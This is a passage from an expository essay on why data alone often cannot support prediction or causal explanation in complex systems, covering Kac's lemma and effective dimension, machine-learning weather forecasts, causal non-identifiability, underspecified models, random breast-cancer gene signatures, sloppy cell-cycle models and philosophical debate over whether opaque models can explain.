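with time counted in readings. A system that spends 1% of its time in a region is there for one reading in a hundred, so on average it comes back after a hundred readings.

The probability of a close match depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each variable ranges over a length L. On a line, a stretch of length ε takes up a fraction ε/L of the whole. In a square the corresponding patch takes up (ε/L)², and in D dimensions the fraction is (ε/L)ᴰ. If the system visits all parts of its range about equally often, this fraction is also the probability of a match, and the forecaster needs a record of length

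M ~ (L/ε)ᴰ

The formula leaves out a constant that differs between systems, so it shows how fast the number of records needed grows but only roughly how large it is. If L/ε = 10, each variable must be matched to within a tenth of its range. With three dimensions, the forecaster then needs about 1,000 records. With ten, she needs 10 billion, more than the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. With fifty, she needs 10⁵⁰. If everybody alive had supplied one record per second since the Big Bang, there would be fewer than 10²⁸.

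The same arithmetic applies to a collection of patients. If a randomly chosen patient has a probability P of closely matching a new patient, a doctor has to look through 1/P records on average to find a match.

Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on Lorenz-96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a caricature of the atmosphere. It has N variables arranged in a ring, like weather readings around a circle of latitude, and each one changes according to

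dXₙ/dt = Xₙ₋₁(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ₋₂) − Xₙ + F

where F is a constant push from outside. They set F to 5 and ran the equations with 20 variables and with 21. Both versions are chaotic. With 21 variables, about 100 past states were enough to find a match within 1% of the greatest possible distance. With 20 variables, ten million were not enough.

The version with 20 variables was much harder than the one with 21 because its attractor has a higher dimension. An attractor is the set of states a system settles onto, which here is smaller than the full set its variables could in principle take. Its dimension, which need not be a whole number, was about 3.1 with 21 variables and 6.6 with 20. Making the match ten times closer therefore takes about 1,300 times as much data with 21 variables and 4 million times as much with 20. Cecconi and colleagues chose these settings to show that a system with fewer variables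 can need more data, but the dimension usually rises with the number of variables.

### Effective dimension and the tides

The D in the formula is thus the effective dimension, the number of independent variables that matter at the chosen level of detail. It can be much smaller than the number of measurable variables. In another of Lorenz's models, each of five large, slow variables is coupled to ten small, fast ones. Very close matches must agree on the fast variables too, so the effective dimension is about 10. For rough matches it is about 3, so a forecaster who cares only about the slow variables needs far fewer records.

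Tides are a practical example. Their governing equations have been known since Laplace, but the shapes of coasts and sea beds make them too hard to solve for a particular harbour. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted water levels by adding together 10 or 20 regular oscillations, whose sizes they estimated from the harbour's past records. The method worked even though tides are chaotic and turbulent. Later studies found that tides have an effective dimension between 3 and 4 at the scale that matters to ships. With L/ε = 10 and D = 4, the formula gives about 10,000 readings, or fourteen months of hourly measurements.

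But tide prediction also relied on theory. Kelvin and Darwin took the periods of the oscillations from the known motions of the Moon and Sun, so they needed data only to find the size of each oscillation.

Lorenz did not find a close match in records of the atmosphere. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, estimate that the atmosphere's dimension is probably between 1,000 and 10,000, so finding a match would require a record whose length is a number with at least a thousand zeros. They consider a match within 5% practically impossible to find even when the dimension is only 6 or 7.

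Applying the formula to a cell or a patient requires knowing the effective dimension, which Coveney and colleagues do not give. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but many of them become more or less active together, so the effective dimension must be lower, possibly much lower. It also depends on the question. Predicting whether a patient will be alive in a year may take a handful of variables, while predicting how her cells will respond to an untried drug may take hundreds. The claim that biological data are tiny is convincing for a complete description of the body, but doctors rarely need one.

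Somebody still has to find the few variables that matter. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, call this an art that follows no fixed procedure, and illustrate it with weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a disappointing six-hour forecast by hand from observations made on 20 May 1910. His equations were correct, but they also described fast waves that have no bearing on the weather. Decades later, Jule Charney and John von Neumann got useful forecasts from simplified equations that left those waves out. Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that more data may lead to worse predictions. The example doesn't quite support that, since Richardson's problem was too much detail in his equations rather than too much data, but it does show how much a forecast depends on the level of description.

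Gammaitoni and Vulpiani make a similar point about BACON, a program from the 1980s that rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. The program's users gave it the distances and times, whereas Kepler started from the positions of planets in the sky and had to work out which two quantities to compare.

### Models with built-in assumptions

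The limit Cecconi and colleagues state applies to analysis "without any guess on the underlying dynamics". A model that starts with a good guess can need much less data. Suppose that 50 variables have ten levels each, and that each variable raises or lowers a patient's risk by its own amount, whatever the values of the others. Matching each new patient to an earlier one with the same values would take 10⁵⁰ records, one for each combination of values. A model that assumes the variables act separately has only 500 numbers to estimate, so a few thousand patients might be enough.

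A model's assumption about how effects combine has to be roughly right. If one drug is dangerous only for people who also take another, a model that adds up the drugs' separate effects will give the wrong risk for those people, however many records it has.

Most machine learning models make such guesses. Many image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small filter to every part of a picture, so each picture supplies thousands of examples. Machine learning has also successfully predicted protein structures, although the number of possible proteins is astronomically large. Kac's lemma is therefore a strong objection to Anderson's proposal to analyse data without hypotheses, but a much weaker one to machine learning as people practise it.

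### Weather forecasting in 2026

Coveney and colleagues gave weather forecasting as a case where theory is clearly better, since equations for the motion of air, together with live data, predicted the weather much better than averages of past weather. That is still true, but machine learning is now a stronger alternative than those averages. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added machine learning models called AIFS to its operational forecasting, alongside its physical model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS does better than the physical model on most measures, with errors typically 5–15% lower several days ahead. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

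If the atmosphere has a thousand dimensions or more, a few decades of records could never contain a close match for today's weather. AIFS and similar models evidently use a better method than searching for one. This may be possible partly because tomorrow's weather in one place depends mostly on today's weather nearby, and the same physical laws apply everywhere, so a single map of the globe contains many examples of how a region's weather develops.

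Another part is that physical theory went into the data. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physical model. The physical model fills the gaps between weather stations, satellites and aircraft consistently with the laws of physics. Most machine learning forecasts also start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that meteorologists produce in the same way.

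ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an exception, a system called AI-DOP that forecasts from observations without that intermediate picture. ECMWF was only starting to run it in real time in November 2026. If it came to match the other models, the argument that they depend on physics in their data would be much weaker.

Weather records also offer a test of the claim that fitted models cannot extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three machine learning models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind would break local records and by how much, and they concluded that the limit was structural. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Beyond the record*. Those models gave a single forecast, and training had pushed them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too moderate if checked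 only on days that turned out extreme.

Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four machine learning systems that each produce a range of forecasts, and compared them with ECMWF's equivalent physics-based system on the weather of 2022. In forecasts made two days ahead, the machine learning systems had 18–34% lower error for heat that broke the local records of 1979–2021, and 34–41% lower error for record-breaking cold. Results for wind were mixed. The advantage in heat was even larger for temperatures far above the record, but that comparison included only 28 actual cases, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

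The choice of score affects which weather model appears to forecast extremes best. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the physical model tended to do best when they scored only the extremes that happened, but the machine learning models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms.

A local record may not be new to a model trained on global data, either, because a temperature that Brussels has never had may be ordinary in Madrid. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also reports better forecasts of record heat from machine learning, but does not rule out limits in extrapolating beyond the training data. So Coveney and colleagues were too sweeping about extrapolation, although nobody has yet shown that these models work in an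 atmosphere unlike any on record.

Biology has nothing like ERA5, because no general equations of the cell exist to fill the gaps between measurements. Most methods for measuring the activity of all of a cell's genes destroy the cell, so researchers get one snapshot of each cell and cannot see what it does next. Coveney and colleagues object to relying on snapshots of patients for a similar reason. They think charting how a disease develops would take a vast number of snapshots over time.

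### From missing data to missing explanations

Kac's lemma is about prediction, so a conclusion about explanation needs a further argument. Good predictions can come without an explanation. In the 1990s, Coveney used neural networks to predict a cement slurry's thickening time from the infrared spectrum of the dry powder. The method became a commercial product, but he says it did not help him understand the mechanism and so was no help in designing new materials.

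Data coverage matters for explanation because of interventions. On Woodward's account, an explanation must let us correctly infer what would happen if things were different. A new treatment often puts patients into conditions that no record includes, and a model that can only interpolate provides no basis for inferring what would happen there.

Complete records would close much of this gap. They would include smokers who had scrubbed the stains off their fingers, so a doctor could see that these people get lung cancer as often as other smokers. Nobody can collect such records for a system with many dimensions, so researchers need some account of how the system works. Even complete records would only give them an enormous table in which to look up answers one by one. A doctor could use the table without understanding the disease, which for de Regt and others means grasping what it depends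 on.

### Two ideas of theory

Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, an essay in *eLife*, that even the most impressive atlases of cells capture only a small fraction of the states that living systems can be in. What a model learns from these atlases therefore depends heavily on its prior assumptions, which the authors want theory to supply. For instance, if biologists know whether a gene responds mainly to nearby stretches of DNA or also to distant ones, they can choose a neural network suited to that.

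Fine and colleagues treat explanation as a separate question. They expect "virtual cells", models meant to simulate how a cell behaves under many conditions, to speed up discovery. But they argue that an accurate simulator would not reveal why a cell ends up in one state instead of another, since it might rely on statistical regularities that do not fully reflect the mechanism.

Fine and colleagues mean something different by "theory" than Coveney and colleagues do. For Coveney and colleagues, a theory is a mathematical model whose quantitative predictions have held up in experiments. Following Galileo and Newton, they say that science has no interest in causes, which is hard to reconcile with their call for mechanistic theories. They class evolutionary theory as a way of rationalising observations after the event. Fine and colleagues, who draw on Kitcher's idea of unification, treat Darwin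 as the best example of what theory can do for biology, because he explained facts about fossils, embryos and the distribution of species with one set of principles.

This disagreement affects what a machine learning model would have to offer beyond prediction. A model that predicts well in new conditions already meets much of Coveney and colleagues' standard for a theory, though it lacks a precise account of how its terms relate to measurements. By Fine and colleagues' standard, the same model could still explain very little.

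Fine and colleagues also warn against too much theory. They cite Dubova and colleagues, whose formal modelling of how scientists choose experiments suggests that scientists who only test their current theories miss unexpected patterns that could lead to better ones. Fine and colleagues think that settling on a theory too early could draw attention to whatever is easiest to explain in a field like single-cell biology, where researchers only partly understand the structure of their data.

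## Why models with different mechanisms can fit the same data

Some medical questions can't be answered by collecting more of the same data. Suppose doctors have tested everyone in a country for one blood marker and one disease. Half the people carry the marker, and the disease affects 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. The marker is a good predictor of the disease, but the doctors could not tell from these records whether removing the marker would prevent any cases.

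### Three mechanisms behind one table

For every 1,000 people, the records contain:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 400 | 100 |
| No marker | 100 | 400 |

The marker might be a toxic protein that raises the risk of disease from 20% to 80%. A treatment that kept everybody free of it would then cut the share of people with the disease from 50% to 20%.

The disease might instead cause the marker. Suppose half the people fall ill for reasons unrelated to the marker, damaged tissue then releases the marker in 80% of them, and 20% of healthy people have it anyway. This also gives 400 ill carriers and 100 healthy ones. Clearing the marker from everyone's blood would still leave 50% of them ill.

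Or a third factor might cause both the marker and the disease. If half the people have a gene variant that always produces the marker and separately raises the risk of disease from 20% to 80%, the table is again the same, and removing the marker again leaves 50% ill.

P(disease | marker) is 0.8 under all three mechanisms, but P(disease | do(no marker)) is 0.2 under the first and 0.5 under the other two. Models of the three mechanisms would get the same score on any test set drawn from this population.

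The table does narrow the answer a little. Removing the marker changes nothing for people who never had it, so 100 of them stay ill. Nobody has observed the 500 carriers without the marker, so the table allows for anywhere from none to all of them being ill afterwards. The share of people with the disease could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%. It would reach 60% only if the marker had been protecting the 100 carriers who are healthy now. Testing another million people would make the 80% and 20% figures more precise but would not narrow the range.

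*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves the same point for sequences of treatments. For any sequence, there is a different model of the patients that produces exactly the same records but a different outcome if every patient received that sequence. The proof assumes only that some patients in the records did not receive the sequence.

### What observation can and cannot settle

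With three variables, observational data can sometimes rule out a causal diagram. Flu and appendicitis both cause fever. They are roughly unrelated in the whole population, but among people with a fever, those without flu are more likely to have appendicitis. A correlation that appears only among people with the same value of a third variable suggests that two arrows in the diagram point to that variable.

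The barometer gives the opposite pattern, because its correlation with the storm disappears among days with the same air pressure. That pattern fits more than one arrangement of causes, as discussed with Salmon. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that, in general, observation cannot distinguish two causal diagrams if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of arrows from two unconnected variables to a third.

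The rule assumes no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. To infer a diagram from data, researchers usually also assume faithfulness, which means that effects do not cancel out exactly. If a contraceptive pill caused blood clots directly but prevented just as many by preventing pregnancies, the pill and clots would look unrelated.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption about hidden causes. It describes a system as a set of observed variables, each a function of other observed variables and unobserved background factors. Such a system determines the answers to three layers of questions. The lowest layer is about what people would observe, the middle one about what would happen under an intervention, and the top one about what would have happened to the same individuals if something had been different.

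Under their causal hierarchy theorem, answers at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layer above. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. Whatever the true system is, some other system produces the same observations but responds differently to an intervention. If any observed variable in the true system depends on another, the proof uses a rival system in which a single hidden factor sets all the observed variables, so changing one never affects the rest. The marker example includes a rival of this kind, with the gene variant as the hidden factor.

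A lack of correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect either. In one of their examples, half the patients take a drug, and half of the takers and half of the non-takers recover. The drug may do nothing. But the same data could also come from four equally large groups of patients, one of which would recover only with the drug and happens never to take it. Giving the drug to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

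Experiments leave similar gaps in explaining what happens to individuals. Suppose that in a perfect randomised trial, half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated patients. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, describe a system with these results in which half the patients would recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The trial would give the same results if the drug had no effect on anyone. So even ideal experiments may not show why a particular patient recovered. There are exceptions, such as a system in which one variable always copies another, but a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

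The theorem requires a finite number of variables and values, and no causal loops. It allows any functions and any hidden causes, so it is very general, but this also limits the conclusions it supports. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem does not show that causal inference is impossible in general, because researchers who know something about the system can rule out many of the competing models.

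### Breaking the tie

An experiment can distinguish the first mechanism in the marker example from the other two. If doctors keep a random 100 people free of the marker and leave another 100 alone, they should expect about 20 cases in the first group and 50 in the second if the marker causes the disease, and about 50 in each if it doesn't. A second experiment, in which doctors prevent the disease, can distinguish the other two. The share of people with the marker would fall from 50% to 20% if the disease causes the marker, and stay at 50% if the gene variant does.

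Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues automate this search in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). Their program starts with a list of models that fit the observations, finds an intervention for which some of them predict different outcomes, tries it on the real system, and drops those that predicted the wrong outcome. It stops when no intervention below a set cost would separate the remaining models.

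The researchers tested the program on neural networks that read images of handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. After training on 60,000 examples, ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time, as often as answers based on colour alone would. The program needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

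The method's guarantee holds only if the true mechanism is on the starting list of candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some guarantees were false with no sign of error, and twenty more random edits exposed only 69% of the false ones. This is a greater concern for biologists than for programmers, because biologists seldom have a complete list of possible mechanisms.

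Knowing the time order of variables helps less. If stored blood samples show that the marker appears years before the disease begins, the disease does not cause the marker, but a gene variant could still cause both. Ibeling and Icard proved that the hierarchy theorem holds even when researchers know the time order of all the variables.

Otherwise researchers have to rely on assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat these assumptions as part of what distinguishes causal inference from the study of associations. If there are no hidden common causes, every effect is proportional to its cause, and the noise does not follow a bell curve, researchers can recover the whole causal model from observation alone. But Ibeling and Icard also show that assumptions strong enough to allow such inferences in general cannot be verified statistically. To be sure that no hidden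 factor causes both the marker and the disease, a doctor needs evidence from outside the table, such as earlier experiments on how the body makes the marker.

### Equally accurate machine learning models

The three mechanisms in the marker example imply the same probabilities for every possible observation. Machine learning models can have much less in common and still score equally well, because they only need to make about the same number of errors. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

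In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on things like the random numbers from which training starts.

Underspecification differs from cases in which the most accurate model is bound to be a bad one. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflected some of the surgeons' judgement, any model with the best possible score on those images would have used them, and retraining would probably have led to the same fault. With underspecification, a good model may be among the models with equal test scores, but the scores give no reason to choose it over the others.

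Researchers looked for underspecification by training the same model several times with only small changes, such as different random starting values, and comparing the copies on data that differed from the training data in some relevant way.

Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs performed about equally well on 3,712 ordinary test images. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type not in the training data, and a difference in variation this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on each camera type in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

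The results for a model that classifies skin conditions are weaker. Ten copies of the model differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. But D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types, and only one showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). They call the analysis exploratory.

The third medical model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Researchers trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs and five random starts for each. On a measure of accuracy suited to rare events, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, changes that should have little to do with how the kidneys work.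 Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning and order extra tests at other times for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test reflects what the staff already suspect.

Accuracy fell, and the versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random starting values changed their decisions for different numbers of patients, and mostly for different patients. Someone who examined only one version to learn what precedes kidney injury could draw a conclusion about the role of test timing that didn't hold for another.

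Simple models have the same problem when their inputs overlap. People tend to inherit neighbouring gene variants together, so a score that adds up genetic risks can use any one variant from a cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice from every cluster. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more for participants from other backgrounds. A score's accuracy in the first group barely predicted its accuracy in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

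### Random genes and breast cancer

Gene expression signatures in cancer research are an example of this problem. A signature is a set of genes whose combined activity in a tumour predicts how the patient will do. Many studies have used signatures to argue that a mechanism matters in people. The researchers find a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, identify the genes that change with it, and show that patients whose tumours show the same changes die sooner.

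Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether a gene signature's association with survival is good evidence that the mechanism it marks is involved in the cancer. They used signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughing after a meal and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both predicted survival among 295 Dutch breast cancer patients.

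They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Only 18 of the 47 predicted survival better than at least 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

The main reason seems to be how fast the tumour cells divide. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissues most closely follows that of PCNA, the gene for a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of the genes they measured were correlated with this index, so a handful of genes picked at random will nearly always include some that are. When they adjusted the data for the index, most of the association between signatures and survival disappeared, although a few published signatures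 remained strongly predictive.

This does not prove that the other mechanisms are irrelevant. If stem cells make a tumour grow by speeding up cell division, adjusting for cell division would hide a real effect, much as adjusting for birth weight hides some of the harm of smoking. Venet and colleagues showed that an association with survival, however significant, is poor evidence for any particular mechanism, because most sets of genes are associated with survival. They stress that they did not show that cell division drives the disease.

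*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the unrelated signatures predicted survival only weakly and in only one group of patients, and that a signature with a real biological basis should also work in other groups. This is a reasonable criticism of the laughter and mouse signatures, but it has less force against the main comparison, which Venet and colleagues repeated on a second group of patients. In that group, only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of the random ones.

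*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports a similar result from 48,000 random signatures. According to *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks*, Goh and Wong found the problem in other diseases too. The problem may be much smaller in some cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of over five million random signatures, only 1,138 predicted outcome in all of the first three groups of patients tested. None of these did so in a fourth group. This test was stricter than the one for breast cancer, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

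Emmert-Streib (*Grand Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Molecular Medicine*, 2021) concludes that signatures of this kind are useful for predicting breast cancer outcomes but have no value for revealing causes. The second claim is a little too strong, because 18 signatures outperformed the random ones they were compared with and might still give researchers hypotheses to test.

Doctors can use signatures without knowing the answer. MammaPrint, which combines the activity of 70 genes, has had US Food and Drug Administration approval since 2007. *From hype to reality* (Fröhlich, Balling and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the test helps doctors choose which patients should have chemotherapy after surgery, and notes that many different signatures can separate the same patients about equally well.

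### Mechanistic models with too many free parameters

Writing a mechanism into a model does not remove the problem. The epidemic model described earlier has an infection rate β and a recovery rate γ. Early in an epidemic, nearly everybody is still susceptible, so the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ per day, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that early counts reveal only this difference. Here are two invented epidemics that look the same at first:

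| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β, per day | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average time infectious | 10 days | 1 day |
| Early growth rate, β − γ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest share infectious at once | 30% | 1.5% |
| Growth rate if people halve their contacts early on | 0.05 | −0.4 |

In both epidemics, the number of infectious people doubles every three and a half days, but halving contacts only slows the first and ends the second. Even though the model has the right equations in both cases, a health minister who had only the early counts could not tell which epidemic the country had. A study of how long patients stay infectious would show which it was.

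A model's parameters are non-identifiable if different combinations of their values produce exactly the same observations, as with β and γ here. More precise counts from the same early weeks would not show which combination is correct.

Sloppiness is a different property, though the two often occur together. In a sloppy model, the output depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on the rest. If a nurse measures the level of a drug in a patient's blood many times in one minute, the readings give a precise average level but a poor estimate of how fast it is falling. The rate of fall is identifiable, because a better instrument would reveal it, but readings taken within a minute hardly depend on it. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues found sloppiness in all 17 of the systems biology models they examined.

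*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) explains why modellers often welcome sloppiness, which means that most of a model's reaction rates barely affect its forecast. Such a model can forecast well even if nobody has measured most of those rates. But its good forecast is then hardly any evidence that the rates are right, or that the processes they stand for take place in the cell. There may sometimes be no single right mechanism, because different molecular arrangements can do the same job in living cells. Biologists may then do better to look for what the arrangements have in common.

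The main example is the cell cycle in the embryo of the African clawed frog. A protein called cyclin B builds up and, together with the enzyme Cdk1, pushes the cell into division. The two also activate a protein complex that destroys cyclin B, and the cycle starts again. Several other proteins make the entry into division abrupt.

A detailed model represents the reactions among all these proteins with five variables and 13 free parameters. A smaller model, with two variables and three free parameters, replaces the proteins that form the switch with an experimentally measured curve of how the destroying complex responds to cyclin B and Cdk1. Both models produce similar oscillations.

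Gelens and colleagues also asked which rates of making and destroying cyclin B would give a cycle of about 40 minutes. A much wider range of rates worked in the detailed model than in the small one, because changes in the other reaction rates can compensate. They do not conclude that a small model's parameters are always easier to determine, because further measurements could narrow the range for the detailed model.

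Unlike the three mechanisms for the marker, the two cell-cycle models are compatible because they describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. The small model is enough to explain why a switch combined with steady production of cyclin B gives a repeating cycle. A biologist needs the large model to work out what would happen if one of the switch proteins were missing.

Whole-cell simulations, which follow individual kinds of molecules through a complete cell cycle, are at the far end of the scale. The first, in 2012, simulated the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. A 2026 simulation of a cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes also tracks where molecules are inside the cell. These models have thousands of uncertain parameters, and the modellers had to take many of the values from related organisms or from experiments done under other conditions.

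A large simulation can still be simple enough to test rule by rule. Gelens and colleagues point to simulations of the cell's internal skeleton that contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins but follow only a few rules. Researchers can vary each rule and see, for example, whether the filaments still form star shapes without the motors. A whole-cell simulation has far too many combinations to try, and each run takes a lot of computing.

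They describe their claim about whole-cell models as "contingent, not principled", meaning that such models could give understanding but nobody has yet analysed them enough. They recommend simplifying one part of the simulation at a time to see which behaviour remains, and looking for the parameter values at which the behaviour suddenly changes. If the simulated cell still divides normally after a simplification, the missing detail was not necessary for division in the model, but it would take an experiment to find out whether it is necessary in the living cell.

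## Whether an opaque model can give understanding of the world

The people who build a whole-cell simulation write its rules and know what each one stands for. In a neural network, training sets the internal numbers, often millions of them, and the builders usually cannot say what any one number represents in a cell or a patient. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in terms they understand. Philosophers of science disagree about whether biologists can use a model they don't understand to understand something else.

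### The trade-off between prediction and explanation

Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning gets in the way of mechanistic explanation, and does so more the better it works. They start from how molecular biologists build explanations. Some bacteria survive viruses because one of their enzymes cuts the virus's DNA at particular sequences, while a second enzyme chemically marks the bacterium's own DNA so that the first leaves it alone. A biologist who knows this can work out that a bacterium without the second enzyme will cut up its own DNA, and can then do the experiment. Ratti and López-Rubio call a model intelligible if biologists can use it in this way. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

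1. Biologists can turn a list of suspected parts into a mechanistic explanation only if they can work out how changing one part would affect the others.
2. People can do this only when there are fairly few parts.
3. Machine learning models predict better when they include more parts.
4. So the better such a model predicts, the less chance biologists have of turning it into a mechanistic explanation.

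The evidence for the limit on parts comes from the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who studied how people work out the motion of a machine from a diagram. People go through the parts one at a time, and their earlier conclusions fade from memory as they add later ones. Ratti and López-Rubio don't say how many parts are too many.

One example is PARADIGM, an algorithm from 2010 that estimates which pathways have gone wrong in a cancer patient. A pathway here is a set of genes, proteins and other molecules that affect one another. PARADIGM represents the molecules as points in a network and their known influences on one another as positive or negative connections. Each molecule can be activated, normal or deactivated. To estimate a molecule's state, the algorithm adds up the influences of the molecules connected to it. An activated molecule counts as +1 through a positive connection and −1 through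 a negative one. From measurements of some of a patient's molecules, the algorithm can estimate the states of other, unmeasured ones. A larger network may give better estimates, but nobody could keep track of how hundreds of molecules affect one another.

PARADIGM is an odd example of an opaque model, because all its connections come from a database of interactions that biologists already knew about. It is hard to follow because of its size, so the same objection would apply to a whole-cell simulation written by hand.

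López-Rubio and Ratti (2019), in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, use the trade-off between bias and variance to defend the claim about prediction. For example, tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth could be forecast by averaging today's readings. A single global average would be far too warm for the poles. Separate averages for 510 regions would have less bias, and averages for 510,000 regions less still, but many of the small regions would have so few weather stations that one odd reading could change the forecast. More data reduces this variance, so researchers with a lot of data can use a more detailed model. López-Rubio and Ratti add that the same computing methods can handle more input variables, which researchers usually include too.

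López-Rubio and Ratti conclude that biologists who want the best performance from machine learning cannot give a full mechanistic explanation "even in principle". This is the weakest step in their argument, because their premises show only that better performance tends to make such an explanation harder. A model can improve when it is trained on data from more patients, even if nothing new is measured about them, and Shmueli's result shows that leaving out a real cause sometimes improves predictions.

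They also looked for the trade-off in 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a project that ran from 2005 to 2016 and catalogued genetic changes in tumours. Of the 31 main papers, six only measured which mutations went with which tumours, ten also placed the mutated genes in known pathways, and 15 sketched what a few of the genes might do. The other 12 papers compared several types of cancer, and six of them looked for mechanisms those types might share. None of the 43 gave a full account of how a particular cancer arises.

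These counts fit the thesis but hardly test it. López-Rubio and Ratti did not compare the project with cancer research that did not use machine learning, or check whether the papers with more accurate models explained less. A project set up to catalogue mutations might offer few full explanations regardless of its methods.

Other biologists may use the catalogue to find mechanisms, but López-Rubio and Ratti argue that anyone who picks out a few genes for experiments loses sight of the complexity that the algorithms were meant to capture. They also deny that the data could contain a full explanation too complicated for anyone to grasp, because in their view an explanation exists only if someone can put it together.

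### A neural network inside a mechanistic model

Gross argues in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology* that biologists often combine machine learning with older methods, although philosophers tend to picture them choosing between the two. His example is a 2019 study of microRNAs by McGeary and colleagues in David Bartel's group at MIT. A microRNA is a short piece of RNA, about 22 chemical letters long, that binds to the messenger RNA of particular genes. The cell then breaks down that messenger RNA faster and makes less of the protein it encodes. Biologists wanted to know how strongly a given microRNA suppresses a given gene. Even the best earlier methods, which fitted regressions to features such as whether a binding site also occurs in other species, accounted for only a small part of the effect.

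McGeary and colleagues began with experiments. In test tubes, they measured how tightly each of six microRNAs binds to 262,144 short RNA sequences. In human cells, they raised the level of one microRNA at a time and measured how the activity of the genes changed. They then built two models and trained them together:

- A neural network takes part of a microRNA's sequence and 12 letters of messenger RNA, and predicts how tightly they bind.
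- A biochemical model, derived from equations for how microRNAs attach to and detach from messenger RNA, uses those predictions to calculate how many copies will be attached at once and how much faster the cell will break the messenger RNA down.

Training simultaneously reduced the network's errors on the test-tube measurements and the biochemical model's errors on the cell measurements. The combined model did 50% better than the best existing tools on microRNAs left out of the training and in a different line of human cells.

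The combined model is a counterexample to the idea that better prediction must come with worse explanation, because it predicts better than the old regressions and also represents more of the mechanism. López-Rubio and Ratti could reply that only the biochemical model, which has few parts, does any explaining, and that the network doesn't explain why a microRNA binds more tightly to one sequence than to another. Gross largely accepts this, but answers that every explanation in biology stops somewhere. Biologists would accept the biochemical model if all its binding strengths came from laboratory measurements, even though those measurements wouldn't explain the binding either.

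That seems right for a biologist who wants to know which genes a microRNA suppresses, because the network predicts a quantity that has a definite role in the mechanism. A network that predicts a diagnosis directly from a patient's genes does not predict such a quantity, and Gross accepts that the two cases differ.

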